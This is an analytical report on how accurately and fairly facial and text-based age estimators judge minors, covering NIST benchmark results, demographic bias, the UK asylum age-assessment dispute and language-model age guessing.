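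An algorithm that overestimates everyone's age still has a group with the lowest signed error, so that group's ages are not necessarily underestimated. On the Mexican visa photographs, which cover all ages, 30 of the 33 algorithms overestimated age on average, including cognitec-000 by 0.4 years, yoti-003 by 1.6 and roc-001 by 4.0. Some of these algorithms may therefore estimate the ages of East European boys more accurately than those of other minors.

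The order of the groups also changes with age. With cvut-001, East European males have the lowest signed error at ages 14 to 18 and the highest at 35 to 45. With cognitec-000, West African females have the highest signed error up to age 21 but the lowest at most ages from 37 to 45.

The groups with the highest and lowest errors also change with the type of photograph. On application photographs of 17-year-olds, cognitec-000 has its highest signed error for West African girls and its lowest for East European boys. On border photographs, the extremes are East African boys and East Asian girls.

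Adults benefit from looking older, but at 18 the benefit is small under Challenge-25, which stops nearly everyone of that age. In the August 2025 edition, cognitec-000 stopped 86% of 18-year-old West African women, 98% of East European women and more than 99% of East European men. East European women had the lowest average signed error of the twelve groups at 18, but a slightly larger share of them passed than of East European men, which suggests that the women's estimates were more scattered.

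With each year of age from 18 to 71 counted equally, regula-000 stopped 12.6% of adults and yoti-003 stopped 9.2%. A check that stopped everyone from 18 to 24 and nobody older would stop 13%. Most of the adults stopped are therefore probably in their late teens and early twenties, and differences between groups matter most for people a few years above the limit.

### Newer algorithms and the 2026 updates

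Whether group gaps are shrinking depends on how one measures them. Eleven developers had more than one version in the August 2025 edition. From each developer's earliest version to its latest, the gap between the pass rates of girls and boys aged 14 to 17 narrowed in percentage points for nine of the eleven. The ratio between the two rates also grew for nine of the eleven, in some cases only slightly. ROC's software, for example, went from passing 7.3% of girls and 4.1% of boys to passing 4.0% and 1.3%. Both sexes were better protected and the gap in percentage points was smaller, but girls went from 1.8 times as likely as boys to pass to three times as likely.

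Dermalog's error rate for girls rose from 11.2% to 16.7% between its two versions, while its rate for boys fell from 5.1% to 3.4%. The gap between them therefore widened from 6.1 to 13.3 percentage points. Because a new version may not be fairer, a service that updates its estimator needs new figures for each group.

ROC's next algorithm, roc_002, appeared in the update of 13 February 2026. Biometric Update's trade report *ROC impresses in NIST biometric age estimation benchmark, Shufti makes debut* says that it had the lowest MAE of any submission for West African women (2.9 years), West African men (2.5) and South Asian women (2.5), but ranked 12th and 13th for East Asians. The result for West African women is encouraging because they had so often been the group with the largest errors.

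Biometric Update reports that, in the 15 May update, Innovatrics' algorithm had lower average errors for East African men and women, and Cognitec's had lower average errors for East African women. NIST (2026) confirms in its report card for the new Innovatrics algorithm that the company submitted it on 6 May and that the test still uses the same six regions and the Gini coefficient. Cognitec submitted its algorithm on 30 April, according to a second NIST card. The cards support Biometric Update's account of what NIST tested, but the error figures come from Biometric Update.

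East African girls were among the groups that the earlier Innovatrics algorithms missed most often, so a lower MAE for them probably means better protection. But the gap in missed minors would remain if the improvement came mainly from older women.

The most striking change is in Dermalog's new algorithm, which Biometric Update credits with the lowest missed-minor rate at Challenge-25, 1.7% plus or minus 1 point. The article does not specify the ages or the photographs, but the figure most likely refers to 17-year-olds on application photographs, averaged over the twelve groups. The best such average in August 2025 was 1.9%, from idemia-002, so 1.7% would be the lowest. The figure cannot be the lowest rate for ages 14 to 17 on those photographs, because idemia-002 was already below 1% for both sexes at that time.

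If this reading is right, Dermalog has cut its average for 17-year-olds from 13% and 15% in its earlier versions to less than 2%. The rate for East European girls must then have fallen from 31%, because that rate in one of twelve groups would by itself add 2.6 points to the average. The average does not show which group now has the highest rate.

In the May update, Entrust's first entry, an algorithm called Onfido, wrongly stopped 6.0% of women and 12.8% of men, according to Biometric Update. These were the lowest and second-lowest rates NIST had recorded, but men were still about twice as likely as women to face a further check. Software that tends to estimate higher ages for women than for men of the same age would produce this difference, and would probably also miss more girls than boys.

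### Why there is no single best algorithm

Singal (2026), in *NIST age estimation results show why the best algorithm depends*, attributes changes in the rankings to the weighting of ages, demographics, image resolution and the threshold. The leaders in successive updates support this. After the July 2025 update, Biometric Update's *Latest NIST age estimation test shows gains by Cognitec, Idemia, Innovatrics, Yoti* named Yoti as the most accurate for ages 13 to 16 and Idemia as having the lowest missed-minor rate. Biometric Update's *Regula tops NIST facial age estimation benchmark in first appearance* reported that Regula ranked first for MAE across regions in the next update, on 28 August. Regula still ranked first on that measure in January 2026, according to Biometric Update's *Latest NIST FATE sees two new algorithms, fresh focus on interocular distance*.

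NIST's figures match these reports where the two overlap. In the August 2025 edition, regula-000 had the lowest MAE on application photographs of people aged 18 to 24, at 2.2 years, and idemia-002 missed the fewest 17-year-olds. Which result matters more depends on the service. A service that must keep 17-year-olds out of adult content needs few large overestimates, while one that sorts children into narrow age bands needs small errors in both directions.

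Developers advertise the rankings that suit them. ROC (2026) says it is the top provider worldwide for MAE on mugshots. But the mugshot set contains nobody under 17, and Biometric Update ranks the same algorithm 25th for its false positive rate among people aged 17 to 22. A chatbot operator can therefore learn very little from the mugshot ranking about how well the software would protect children.

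Yoti compares NIST's results with its own test results and notes that its software did better on mugshots than on application photographs, which are smaller. In the August 2025 figures, yoti-003 also did better on mugshots, with an MAE of 2.4 years for people aged 18 to 24, compared with 3.3 on application photographs and 4.3 on border photographs. A modern phone takes larger pictures than any of these, so NIST's results may understate how well the software works on a good selfie. But the sets also contain different people, so the images may not account for all of the difference in error. About 72% of the mugshots are of men, and the MAE of yoti-003 is lower for young men than for young women in all three sets.

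## Why faces are misjudged unequally and what narrows the gap

NIST's results show which groups an estimator misjudges, but not why. The causes most likely lie in the training process and the photographs used for it. Researchers have proposed many such causes but tested few of them.

### How an estimator learns

Developers train an age estimator on photographs of people whose ages are on record. Software finds and crops the face in each photograph, and a neural network converts it into a long list of numbers. The network then uses these numbers to produce either a single age or a probability for every possible age. In the second case, the estimate is usually the average of the ages weighted by their probabilities, so a face with a 50% chance of being 16, a 30% chance of being 18 and a 20% chance of being 21 gets an estimate of 17.6. During training, the software compares each estimate with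 the recorded age and adjusts the network to reduce the error, repeating this many times for all the photographs.

*Relative Age Estimation Using Face Images* (Sandhaus and Keller, 2025) describes a system that estimates age in two stages. It makes a first estimate, then retrieves ten photographs of similar-looking people of about that age and estimates how much older or younger the new face is than each of them. Its MAE was 2.47 years on MORPH II, a research collection of 55,134 police mugshots.

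Training usually minimises the total error over all photographs. A two-year error on a 47-year-old therefore counts as much as a two-year error on a 17-year-old, and groups with more photographs have more influence on the result.

### Too few examples

The most common explanation for group gaps is a shortage of training photographs. The UK Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Age Assurance Data Access Study* (2026) cites a survey of research datasets in which 80% of the people with an ethnic label were white. Children are even scarcer, and experts told the department that existing collections contain tens or at most hundreds of them. There may therefore be almost no examples of specific groups such as 15-year-old West African girls.

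MORPH II allows a partial check of this explanation. These are some of the results that Sandhaus and Keller report by age:

| Age | Training photographs | MAE (years) | Standard deviation of the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15–19 | 5,961 | 1.6 | 1.9 |
| 40–44 | 5,772 | 2.6 | 3.3 |
| 55–59 | 753 | 4.6 | 3.4 |
| 60–64 | 192 | 5.7 | 3.1 |
| 65–69 | 56 | 9.6 | 1.5 |

Errors grow quickly for ages with few photographs. Some ages are also harder to judge from a face. There are nearly as many photographs of people in their early forties as of teenagers, but the mean absolute error for the older group is about 60% higher.

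The results by sex and ethnicity are also mixed. Women appear in 15% of the photographs, and the MAE is about 24% lower for men than for women. Sandhaus and Keller attribute this to the larger number of men, but they did not test this by training on equal numbers of each sex. If anything, their ethnic comparison counts against it, because MORPH II has four times as many photographs of Black people as of white people, yet the MAE differs much less between ethnic groups than between the sexes.

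An unbalanced collection like MORPH II can show how an estimator performs on its larger groups, but it cannot separate the effect of having few photographs of women from other things that make women's ages harder to estimate. It also provides little evidence about small groups. Asian women were the one exception to the higher error for women, but MORPH II has only 13 photographs of them, and a test set of one-fifth would contain two or three. The collection includes nobody under 16. Two-thirds of its photographs show Black men, so a good overall score mostly reflects how well the software estimates the ages of Black men with a police record.

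### The pull towards the average

When a photograph leaves the age uncertain, a network that minimises its average error does best by guessing closer to the typical age in its training set. In a simple statistical model,

estimate = k × apparent age + (1 − k) × average training age, where k = τ²/(τ² + σ²)

Here τ is the standard deviation of ages in the training set, and σ measures how far apparent age tends to stray from true age. Suppose the training set has an average age of 35 and τ is 10. If σ is 3 years for one group, its 17-year-olds get an average estimate of 18.5, and about 1% of them pass at Challenge-25. If σ is 5 for another group, the average estimate rises to 20.6 and about 14% pass. These numbers are invented, and the model assumes that the network can detect which photographs are less informative, for example because they are dark. Less informative photographs can therefore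 produce bias as well as scatter, and for teenagers the bias is upwards.

The pull is well documented. It appears in the Aadhaar estimator and in the results on MORPH II, where 65-to-69-year-olds have an MAE of 9.6 years but a standard deviation of only 1.5. This means that nearly all the errors run in the same direction, almost certainly downwards.

The pull may be stronger for some groups, though this is less certain. In NIST's figures for one Cognitec algorithm, West African women had the highest signed errors in youth and the lowest in middle age. A stronger pull would produce this reversal, but so could a real difference in how faces age, and no experiment has yet separated the two.

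### Labels, faces and cameras

Wrong ages in the training data are another proposed cause. Ages in celebrity photo collections are often calculated from the year of the photograph, which may be wrong. Errors would differ between groups if one group's records were less reliable than another's. If many people from a region had documents with the wrong birth year, the network would learn the wrong ages for their faces, and a test that used the same documents would not reveal the error.

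Real differences in how groups age probably contribute to the gap. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology lists them among the possible reasons for larger errors on women, and the academics it interviewed expect some inaccuracy to remain even with perfect data. But differences in ageing cannot explain the largest errors, such as those on African boys that Neurotechnology mostly eliminated in nine months. Cosmetics are a plausible cause of errors on girls, though NIST has not tested this. Glasses can increase errors, but they would create a gap only if some groups wore them more often or if they increased errors more on some faces.

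The evidence is strongest for lighting and cameras. The investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports analysed NIST's data on the algorithm that Cognitec submitted in April 2026. With a cutoff of 18, the algorithm classed more than a third of 16-year-olds as adults in the well-lit application photographs and more than two-thirds in the border photographs. The sex gap also reversed, with girls more likely to pass as adults in the application photographs and boys in the border photographs. The two sets show different people, so lighting and cameras may not explain all of these differences.

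It is less clear how image quality interacts with skin colour. A testing body told the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology that age estimators do worse on darker skin in low light. An academic interviewed by the department doubted that more training data alone would solve the problem, since a dark picture may not contain the details the software needs.

### What retraining and correction can do

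The most direct remedy is to collect photographs of the missing groups. The clearest measured gains come from a related task, classifying faces as male or female. In *Auditing and Mitigating Bias in Gender Classification Algorithms*, Bahiru, Sinshaw and colleagues (2025) trained three identical networks on different collections: UTKFace, FairFace, and BalancedFace, a new one they built to even out the numbers across combinations of age, race and sex. The table shows the share of women each network correctly classified as female.

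| Women | UTKFace | FairFace | BalancedFace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 55.0% | 65.0% | 72.1% |
| Indian | 76.0% | 75.5% | 77.3% |
| White | 83.0% | 79.2% | 78.5% |
| South-East Asian | 86.5% | 80.7% | 79.0% |
| East Asian | 88.2% | 84.5% | 81.0% |
| Highest minus lowest | 33.2 points | 19.5 points | 8.9 points |

Balancing the data more than halved the gap that remained with FairFace, though it slightly lowered overall accuracy. A third of that narrowing came from worse results for East Asian women rather than better results for Black women. The equivalent in an age check would be missing more children from the best-protected group. The same method also may not work as well for age, which requires a finer judgement than sex. Bahiru and colleagues cite earlier work in which classifiers trained on balanced data still performed unequally.

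New photographs, especially of children, are expensive to collect because they require informed consent, which a parent has to give for children under 13. An industry participant in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's study put the cost at about £50 a person. A test set of 15,000 people would cost £750,000, and a collection large enough for training as well would cost about ten times as much. The department concluded that the market is unlikely to pay for this and that nobody knows how much it would improve accuracy.

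Reweighting avoids the expense by making each photograph of a rare group count for more, but it cannot add information. MORPH II has 36,832 photographs of Black men and 102 of Hispanic women, so each photograph of a Hispanic woman would have to count 361 times as much to give the two groups equal influence. Since the collection has about four photographs per person, the network would largely be memorising the faces of about 25 women.

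Developers can also change what the network minimises by adding a penalty for unequal results:

total loss = ordinary error + λ × (highest group rate − lowest group rate)

A larger λ makes results more equal across groups but usually reduces accuracy somewhat. Bahiru and colleagues propose a penalty of this kind, but the networks they compared used an ordinary loss, so the networks' gains come from the data. The penalty requires a group label for every training photograph, and it too can shrink a gap by making results worse for the best-served group.

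Correction after training adjusts the network's output without changing the network. If a test shows that the software overestimates a group by two years, the operator subtracts two years from that group's estimates. In the earlier model, this would make group A equivalent to group C, so the check would miss fewer 17-year-olds but stop more 22-year-olds. Subtraction removes bias but not scatter, so it would not help group D. The operator also has to know which group each user belongs to, which is also a problem with separate cutoffs for each group.

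### The Australian trial

Before Australia barred under-16s from social media in December 2025, its government funded a trial of age-checking products. The Age Check Certification Scheme's *Age Assurance Technology Trial Part D Age Estimation* (2025) covers 13 suppliers and more than 27,000 facial image tests. The best systems had a mean absolute error of 1.3 to 1.5 years, but some systems were less accurate for older adults, for "non-Caucasian users", and for women and girls near the age limits. Indigenous Australians were under-represented in the training data, and suppliers promised to audit their products and broaden their data.

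The trial's main report, Age Assurance Technology Trial's *Part A*, is more reassuring. It acknowledges the shortage of Indigenous training data but reports "no substantial difference in the outcomes" for First Nations people and no significant evidence of unequal error rates across skin tones. But according to Biometric Update's *Age assurance trial’s statement on bias called into question in data analysis*, the Guardian reanalysed the trial's data and found the software less accurate for people of Indigenous or South-East Asian background, with errors in both directions. According to a law firm's summary, Squire Patton Boggs' *New Report Tests Digital Age Checks in Australia*, the trial itself found more false positives among users with darker skin.

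Some of these statements can be reconciled, because a product can be fair by skin tone but unfair by ethnic background. A finding of "no significant evidence" also depends on how many people took part. A trial needs about 430 minors from each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between missing 5% of minors in one group and 10% in another. With fewer, one group's minors could easily be missed twice as often without the difference being statistically significant. The organisers' finding of lower accuracy for non-Caucasian users is therefore the safer guide for a service choosing a product.

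### The UK asylum dispute

The most contested use of these estimators is at the British border. Many asylum seekers arrive without documents, and officials must decide whether to treat them as children. Under current policy, officers treat a person as an adult despite their claim to be a child only if two officers independently judge that the person's appearance and demeanour "very strongly suggest" they are significantly over 18. The Home office, the UK's interior ministry, is testing facial age estimation with Cognitec's software during 2026 and intends to give officers the age estimates starting in 2027.

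The Home Office sets out the government's case for the software in its public guide *Facial age estimation* (2026). It says errors in either direction are dangerous because a child may be placed among adults, or an adult in a children's home or school. It argues that the software gives officers a quick, repeatable estimate to check their judgement against, and spares people the X-rays and scans that ministers once considered. Officers will use it only when they doubt a claimed age, and they will still make the decision. The Home Office accepts that the software's performance varies with ethnicity, skin tone, sex and birthplace.

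Its leaked internal evaluation from April 2025, obtained by Lighthouse Reports, covered seven algorithms and 2.5 million images, mainly visa and residence permit photographs. On average, the best supplier's software estimated 17-year-olds to be over 18. Its average error for sub-Saharan African men was double that for other groups, and for sub-Saharan African girls under 18 it was 4.6 years. People from sub-Saharan Africa were also the largest group whose ages officials questioned in 2025. The evaluation does not make clear whether the best supplier was Cognitec, but Cognitec's results in NIST's test show a similar pattern. With a cutoff of 18, its algorithm classed more than half of West African 16-year-olds as adults, compared with fewer than a quarter of East European 16-year-olds.

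About 500 people in the Home Office's tests had a photograph from their first encounter with officials. These photographs were routinely of worse quality than those taken months later, and the age estimates from them were poor. The testers could not tell whether the poor estimates were due to the camera or to the condition of people who had just made a dangerous journey. Charities argue that stress and exhaustion can age a child's face, as The News International's *AI age checks risk 'adultifying' refugee children* (2026) reports. That is plausible, but the Home Office could not test it systematically.

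A higher cutoff would protect more children, but it would also treat more adults as children and widen the relative gap between demographic groups. Cognitec's algorithm classes West African 16-year-olds as adults more than twice as often as East European 16-year-olds at a cutoff of 18, and more than ten times as often at a cutoff of 24.

Critics differ on the remedy. Human Rights Watch's *The UK’s Discriminatory AI Experiment on Child Refugees* (2026) calls for the government to scrap the plan, and *EFF Joins 60+ Groups Urging the UK to Halt Face Estimation* (Collings, 2026) reports that more than 60 organisations wrote to the responsible minister about it. The immigration law site EIN reports that a consortium of refugee children's charities would allow the technology an advisory role if it were independently validated first. *Classified Before Heard* (Jha, 2026) objects to the timing. The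 first decision on age determines whether a person enters the child or the adult system, normally comes before a lawyer is involved, and carries no right of appeal, so even an advisory estimate could have a large effect.

In reply to Lighthouse Reports, Cognitec said that every algorithm in NIST's test shows demographic bias and that its own algorithm's bias is low for its level of accuracy. The Home Office has commissioned the National Physical Laboratory to review its trials. In October 2026 the Home Office had still not published its impact assessments, according to *Email Shabana Mahmood*, by the campaign group Foxglove.

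### Better or worse than a person?

People also make large errors when judging age. Context, a news site, reported on a boy from central Africa who said he was 16 but whom border officials judged to be 26. POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology office, reports that 17% of the people officials first judged to be adults in the second half of 2025 later turned out to be children. Inspectors found a much higher share, 22 of 29, in a sample from 2023–24, but that sample probably overrepresents mistakes because it consisted of people whose cases had gone on to a local authority for a decision.

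The officials' 17% is the share of people they judged to be adults who turned out to be children, whereas the software's two-thirds is the share of 16-year-olds in the border photographs whom it classed as adults, so the two figures can't be compared directly. Officials judged 43% of disputed cases to be adults in the year to March 2026. At those rates, they would class 430 people in every thousand as adults, of whom 73 would be children. If 500 of the thousand were children, officials would have missed 15% of them; if only 300 were, 24%. The true rate would be higher if some errors were never discovered. The software's two-thirds looks far worse, but it comes from a cutoff of exactly 18, without the margin that officers are supposed to allow. A fair comparison would need both to judge the same disputed arrivals by the same standard.

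People also misjudge some groups more than others. In *The Essence of Innocence* (2014), Goff, Jackson and colleagues showed American students photographs of boys aged 10 to 17 with descriptions of crimes. When the crime was serious, the students overestimated the ages of Black boys by about four and a half years. Researchers use the term adultification for treating Black children as older than they are. The students were judging the ages of crime suspects, so the experiment does not measure how well people judge age from a face alone. Officers who suspect an asylum seeker of lying are arguably in a similar position to the students.

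This matters for the government's claim that software can test an officer's judgement. Suppose officers would wrongly class 20% of children as adults and the software 30%, and a child counts as an adult only if both agree. If their errors are independent, they will miss 6% of the children. If the software misjudges every child the officers do, they will miss 20%, and the software will have added confidence in the decisions without correcting any errors. Both appear to overestimate the ages of many Black children, so their errors are unlikely to be independent. In Lighthouse Reports' *Asylum by Algorithm*, a Human Rights Watch researcher says people tend to trust a computer over their own judgement, which could lead even an officer who was right at first to change their mind.

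Online, age-estimation software usually replaces a typed birth date rather than a human judge, and any child can falsify a typed date. In NIST's Challenge-25 test, Yoti's algorithm stopped most 17-year-olds in every group. A face check can therefore protect every group better than a typed date, even if it protects girls less well than boys.

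## Estimating age from writing

A chatbot often has no photograph of its user, but the user's messages contain two kinds of evidence about age. Content is what people write about, such as a school timetable or a mortgage. Style is how they write, including their spelling, slang, sentence length and use of hedges such as "it depends". Time's *Niiiiiiiiice* quotes two tweets that differ in both. One declares love in capitals, followed by a heart, and the other recommends an article about mobile search design. Most readers would think the first writer is younger.

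Content seems to be the stronger evidence of age, since few 40-year-olds have homework, but the software has to work out whose life a message describes. *Nepotistic Relationships in Twitter and their Impact on Rank Prestige Algorithms* (2010) describes an attempt to find users' ages by searching their Twitter biographies for numbers followed by "years old". The users identified as under 10 were parents of small children. A father who asks a chatbot to explain his daughter's fractions homework could be mistaken for a child in the same way.

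Style reflects the writer even when the text is about someone else, but it is a weaker sign of age. *Why Gender and Age Prediction from Tweets is Hard* (Nguyen, Trieschnigg and colleagues, 2014) lists habits that earlier research had linked to younger writers, including drawn-out spellings such as "niiiice", more slang and capitals, shorter words and sentences, and more references to oneself. These are average differences, and many individuals don't fit them. People also adjust their formality to suit the reader, so the same 16-year-old may write "idk lol" to a friend and "I am uncertain" to an examiner.

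### From word counts to conversations

Early estimators mostly counted words. The one that Nguyen and colleagues used has the form

estimated age = β₀ + β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + … + βₘxₘ

Each x is how often a writer uses a particular word, and each β is a weight that the software learns from writers of known age. If teenagers use "homework" more than adults do, its weight will probably be negative, and each use will lower the age estimate. The formula ignores word order, so it does not directly distinguish a writer's own homework from someone else's.

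Researchers first trained age-estimation models on blogs, whose writers often gave their ages. According to a survey by Peersman, Edwards and colleagues (2022), one early model separated bloggers aged 13 to 17 from those aged 33 to 42 with over 96% accuracy, and from those aged 23 to 27 with 87% accuracy. But these bands leave out ages 18 to 22, the adults whom a service is most likely to mistake for minors. Results were much weaker when researchers set the cutoff at 18. One classifier did only slightly better than always guessing the larger group. A later forensic tool found about 72% of the minors (its recall), and about 72% of the people it flagged were minors (its precision). The studies also typically had at least 250 words from each person, far more than a chatbot has after one or two questions.

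In an online game made by Nguyen and colleagues, players made about 42,000 guesses about the ages of 200 Dutch Twitter users, each time from 20 to 40 tweets. Individual players were wrong by 5.8 years on average and the word-count model by 6.1. Players tended to judge young users too old and older users too young, and the underestimates grew steadily from the late twenties onwards. Nguyen and colleagues attribute this to working life, because people between 30 and 55 are under the most pressure to write standard language, so a 35-year-old and a 50-year-old write much alike. Other research of the period also provides little evidence about older writers. *How well can machine learning predict demographics of social media users?* (2017) reviews 44 studies that predicted age, most of which did not try to distinguish ages above 30 or 40.

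Nguyen and colleagues also argue that language reflects a person's stage of life as well as their age. On this view, a 17-year-old with a full-time job may write more like a 25-year-old colleague than like a former classmate. Some people also write unlike others in their group. For about one user in ten, most players and the word-count model both got even the person's sex wrong.

Some of the "true" ages in this research were annotators' estimates. *ReportAGE* (2021) points out that annotators who estimate ages from profiles may be systematically biased. If annotators assumed that formal writers were older, for example, a model trained on their labels would learn to make the same mistake.

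Neural networks improved the scores, though not for teenagers, the group that matters most for an age limit of 18. *TextAge* (Cheekati, Gupta and colleagues, 2024) trained several networks on about 608,000 sentences. The best one told under-13s from everyone else with an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 0.96 out of 1. When it sorted sentences into age groups, however, it recognised only 11% of those by teenagers. The children's sentences came largely from recordings of young children talking and from children's poems, while many of the adults' came from the reality show *Survivor*. Even the 0.96 may therefore owe a lot to differences between the sources, such as those between poems and television dialogue, rather than to age.

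An operator can give a large language model a conversation and ask how old the writer is, without training the model specially for the task. Because the model uses context, it can in principle tell the father from the daughter, but it may also give a confident answer from very little text. In *Three Invisible Failure Modes in Speech-Based Age Estimation for Child Safety*, Stewart, Kraus and colleagues (2026) gave models transcripts of speech by 250 American children aged about 8 to 11. From 30 seconds of speech, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o each classed the child as over 13 in 52% of their answers. Cutting the transcripts to six seconds raised Gemini's average estimate from 11 years to 16, but reduced the share of GPT-4o's yes-or-no answers that placed the child over 13 to 12%. These are older models, and a transcript lacks the spelling and punctuation of a typed message, so the rates may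 not hold for current chatbots.

### Three exam answers

Lee (2026), in *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?*, tested newer models on three writers who defy the usual pattern, since the youngest wrote the most formally and the oldest the most casually. An extra-credit question on their community-college biology final asked what happiness is and whether they were happy. The 17-year-old wrote that happiness "has numerous interpretations depending on the person" and that he was content with life but unsure if he was happy. The 28-year-old wrote that happiness comes from within, and mentioned her car, her phone and a full belly. The 45-year-old wanted season tickets to the hockey.

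In the blind version of the test, a model had to match the three answers to the labels "17, male", "28, female" and "45, male", using each label once, without being told the answers' source. Random guessing would assign the 17-year-old's answer to one of the adults in 67% of trials. In another version, Lee supplied no labels and asked for each writer's age. An estimate for the 17-year-old counted as correct if it was within three years of his age or was a range that included 17. Across all versions, including several further variations, Lee ran 1,081 sessions on six models. The first three columns of results come from the blind version and the last from the version without labels.

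| Model | Answers matched correctly | 17-year-old's answer given to an adult | Average stated confidence | Close to 17 without labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 94% | 8% | 67% | 26% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 29% | 87% | 33% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 63% | 50% | 64% | 17% |
| Grok 4.5 | 35% | 81% | 73% | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 25% | 81% | 86% | 0% |
| DeepSeek V4 | 23% | 90% | 88% | 0% |

The three weakest models did worse than chance on the 17-year-old's answer, so something in it misled them. They mostly attributed it to the 28-year-old woman. Each label combined an age with a sex, so some of these errors could have come from misjudging the writer's sex. That cannot be the whole explanation, because the same three models never came close to his age when Lee removed the labels.

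Matching is easier than estimating an age without a list of candidates, because a model can work by elimination. A service has no such list, so the last column is closer to its situation. But that column does not show how often the boy would have been protected as a minor. An estimate of 20 counts as correct although it makes him an adult, and an estimate of 13 counts as wrong although it would have protected him. Gemini's 33% also comes from only 18 trials.

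Small changes to the prompt had large effects on some models. When Lee mentioned that the answers came from a community-college biology final, Claude Fable 5's accuracy fell from 94% to 69%. The model may have used the setting as a clue to the writers' ages, though Lee did not test this. Describing the source as a written survey left its accuracy at 94%. Lee also tried adding a sentence asking the model to consider that people may adapt their register to their audience, as a student does for a teacher. This raised GPT-5.6 Sol's accuracy from 63% to 84% but made no detectable difference to the three weakest models. An operator could easily add such a sentence, but it is unlikely to make a poor estimator much more accurate.

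The 8% and the 90% are not estimates of the share of teenagers whom these models would miss. Three texts can show that a mechanism exists, but not how common it is. Running the same answers through the models hundreds of times measures precisely how the models treat those answers, but adds no information about other writers. Lee's design also depends on a teenager who writes unlike the stereotype, and the models would probably do better with one who fits it. Lee did not give the task to people, who might have found it just as hard. The signed originals are lost, so nobody can recheck the ages.

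### Minors in generated conversations

*Implicit Minor Detection from Multi-Turn Dialogue in High-Risk AI Interactions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses a much larger dataset of 8,328 generated conversations in Chinese. The researchers generated about half of them from anonymised posts by people seeking psychological help, and the rest from the topics of school textbooks and of adult courses and examinations. In the second half, a speaker counts as a minor if the topic came from a school curriculum. The test therefore partly measures whether a model can recognise generated imitations of how minors talk.

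Zhang and colleagues made the task difficult. The adults in their data include university students, candidates for professional examinations, and young people with troubles like those of adolescents. None of the 1,665 test conversations states the speaker's age or stage of education.

The two methods compared use the same small Gemini model. In the first, the model receives a detailed prompt and answers directly. In the second, it follows rules that require it to quote words from the conversation as evidence, attribute each clue to the right person, and give clear facts, such as a school assignment, priority over weak clues, such as tone or emotion. It also receives up to three similar cases as a check on consistency. Another model improved the rules over several rounds by examining errors on a separate set of conversations.

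| Measure | Direct prompt | Framework |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 88.2% | 90.4% |
| Precision | 83.2% | 93.6% |
| F1 | 0.856 | 0.920 |
| Average precision | 0.882 | 0.957 |

Average precision measures how well the model's confidence scores rank minors above adults. The recall and precision figures imply that the framework cut the share of misflagged adults from about 18% to 6%, while the share of missed minors fell only from 12% to 10%. The framework therefore mainly helped adults who resemble minors. Half of the test speakers were minors, which also inflates the precision. On a service where one user in ten is a minor, the same error rates would give a precision of about 62%, so more than a third of the people flagged would be adults.

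The comparison with people is less favourable to the framework. Fifty untrained adults judged 40 of the test conversations, most of them chosen for their difficulty. They were right 73% of the time on average, while the framework scored 60%, 78% and 65% in three runs. A majority vote of the 50 people was right 87% of the time, excluding two conversations on which they split evenly.

Calculations from the published scores show that the framework missed 12, 8 and 12 of the 22 minors in its three runs on these 40 conversations, but wrongly flagged only 4, 1 and 2 of the 18 adults as minors. The majority vote missed 5 of 20 minors and wrongly flagged no adults. When there is little evidence of age, minors are apparently mistaken for adults much more often than adults are mistaken for minors.

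The framework also favours this outcome by recording "not a minor" whenever the model marks the evidence as insufficient. Zhang and colleagues stress that this does not verify adulthood, and suggest that a real service could ask for clarification or apply a more cautious policy. Without such a step, the rule fails to protect minors who reveal little, such as a child who asks one abrupt question about self-harm, a new user, or a teenager who has learned not to mention school. It also fails to protect minors whose clues the model does not recognise.

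Stewart and colleagues call this kind of policy "fail-open" and the opposite "fail-safe". The choice can matter more than the model's accuracy. In one of their tests on six-second recordings of children, GPT-4o often gave no usable answer. Treating every non-answer as a child would have passed a child as over 13 in 15% of the checks, compared with 80% if every non-answer were treated as an adult. Newer models also sometimes decline to answer. GPT-5.6 Sol refused in 15 of Lee's sessions, in some cases because age cannot reliably be inferred from an anonymous text. That is a reasonable answer, but the service still has to decide which rules to apply.

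### When formality passes for maturity

The misjudgment of Lee's 17-year-old is the kind of error to expect from relying on averages. Older people write more formally on average, so a model that treats formality as a sign of age will often be right. It will go wrong with people who write unusually formally or informally for their age, mistaking a studious teenager who uses complete, hedged sentences for an adult, and an adult who types in lower case with plenty of slang for a minor.

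People make this mistake too. In *Analyzing Biases in Human Perception of User Age and Gender from Text* (2016), Flekova, Carpenter and colleagues asked annotators to guess the ages of 826 Twitter users from their tweets. The annotators took politics, business and longer words as signs of greater age, and slang and the word "I" as signs of youth. Most of these associations were real, but the annotators relied on them too heavily. For example, posts about golf and similar sports had a correlation of 0.28 with guessed age but only 0.09 with true age. Language models could have learned the same exaggerations from human writing, although Lee's experiment cannot establish where the models' errors came from.

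In the earlier invented example, the group's way of writing shifted the model's scores. If formality shifted a model's scores as much, a service could protect most teenagers who write casually but miss half of those who write formally. A model could also underestimate the age of speakers of African American English and people writing in a second language if it treats their departures from standard English as signs of youth.

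AI writing tools make age even harder to estimate from text. Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues (2025), in *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity*, had language models polish texts by people whose ages they knew. The meaning hardly changed, but classifiers became more likely to place the writers in older age groups. The classifiers' average F1 score for age fell from 0.35 to 0.26, the largest drop of any trait in the study and barely above the 0.24 expected from random guessing. If the effect holds for teenagers, a teenager who pastes an AI-polished essay into a chatbot will seem older than one who pastes in the first draft.

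Zhang and colleagues give priority to content over style, which should help in estimating the age of a studious teenager who mentions a school timetable, but is of little help when the teenager asks a formal question about medication and doesn't mention school.

### Whether stated confidence reveals the errors

An operator can catch mistakes by sending users for a further check whenever the model is unsure, but only if the model tends to be less confident when it is wrong. In Lee's experiment, only Claude Fable 5 showed this pattern, and the correlation between confidence and correctness was weak, at 0.12. The correlation was close to zero for GPT-5.6 Sol and DeepSeek V4. It was negative for Gemini 3.1 Pro (−0.14), Grok 4.5 (−0.21) and GPT-4o (−0.27). These three models tended to be more confident when they were wrong, so checking their least confident answers would have meant checking more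 of the correct ones.

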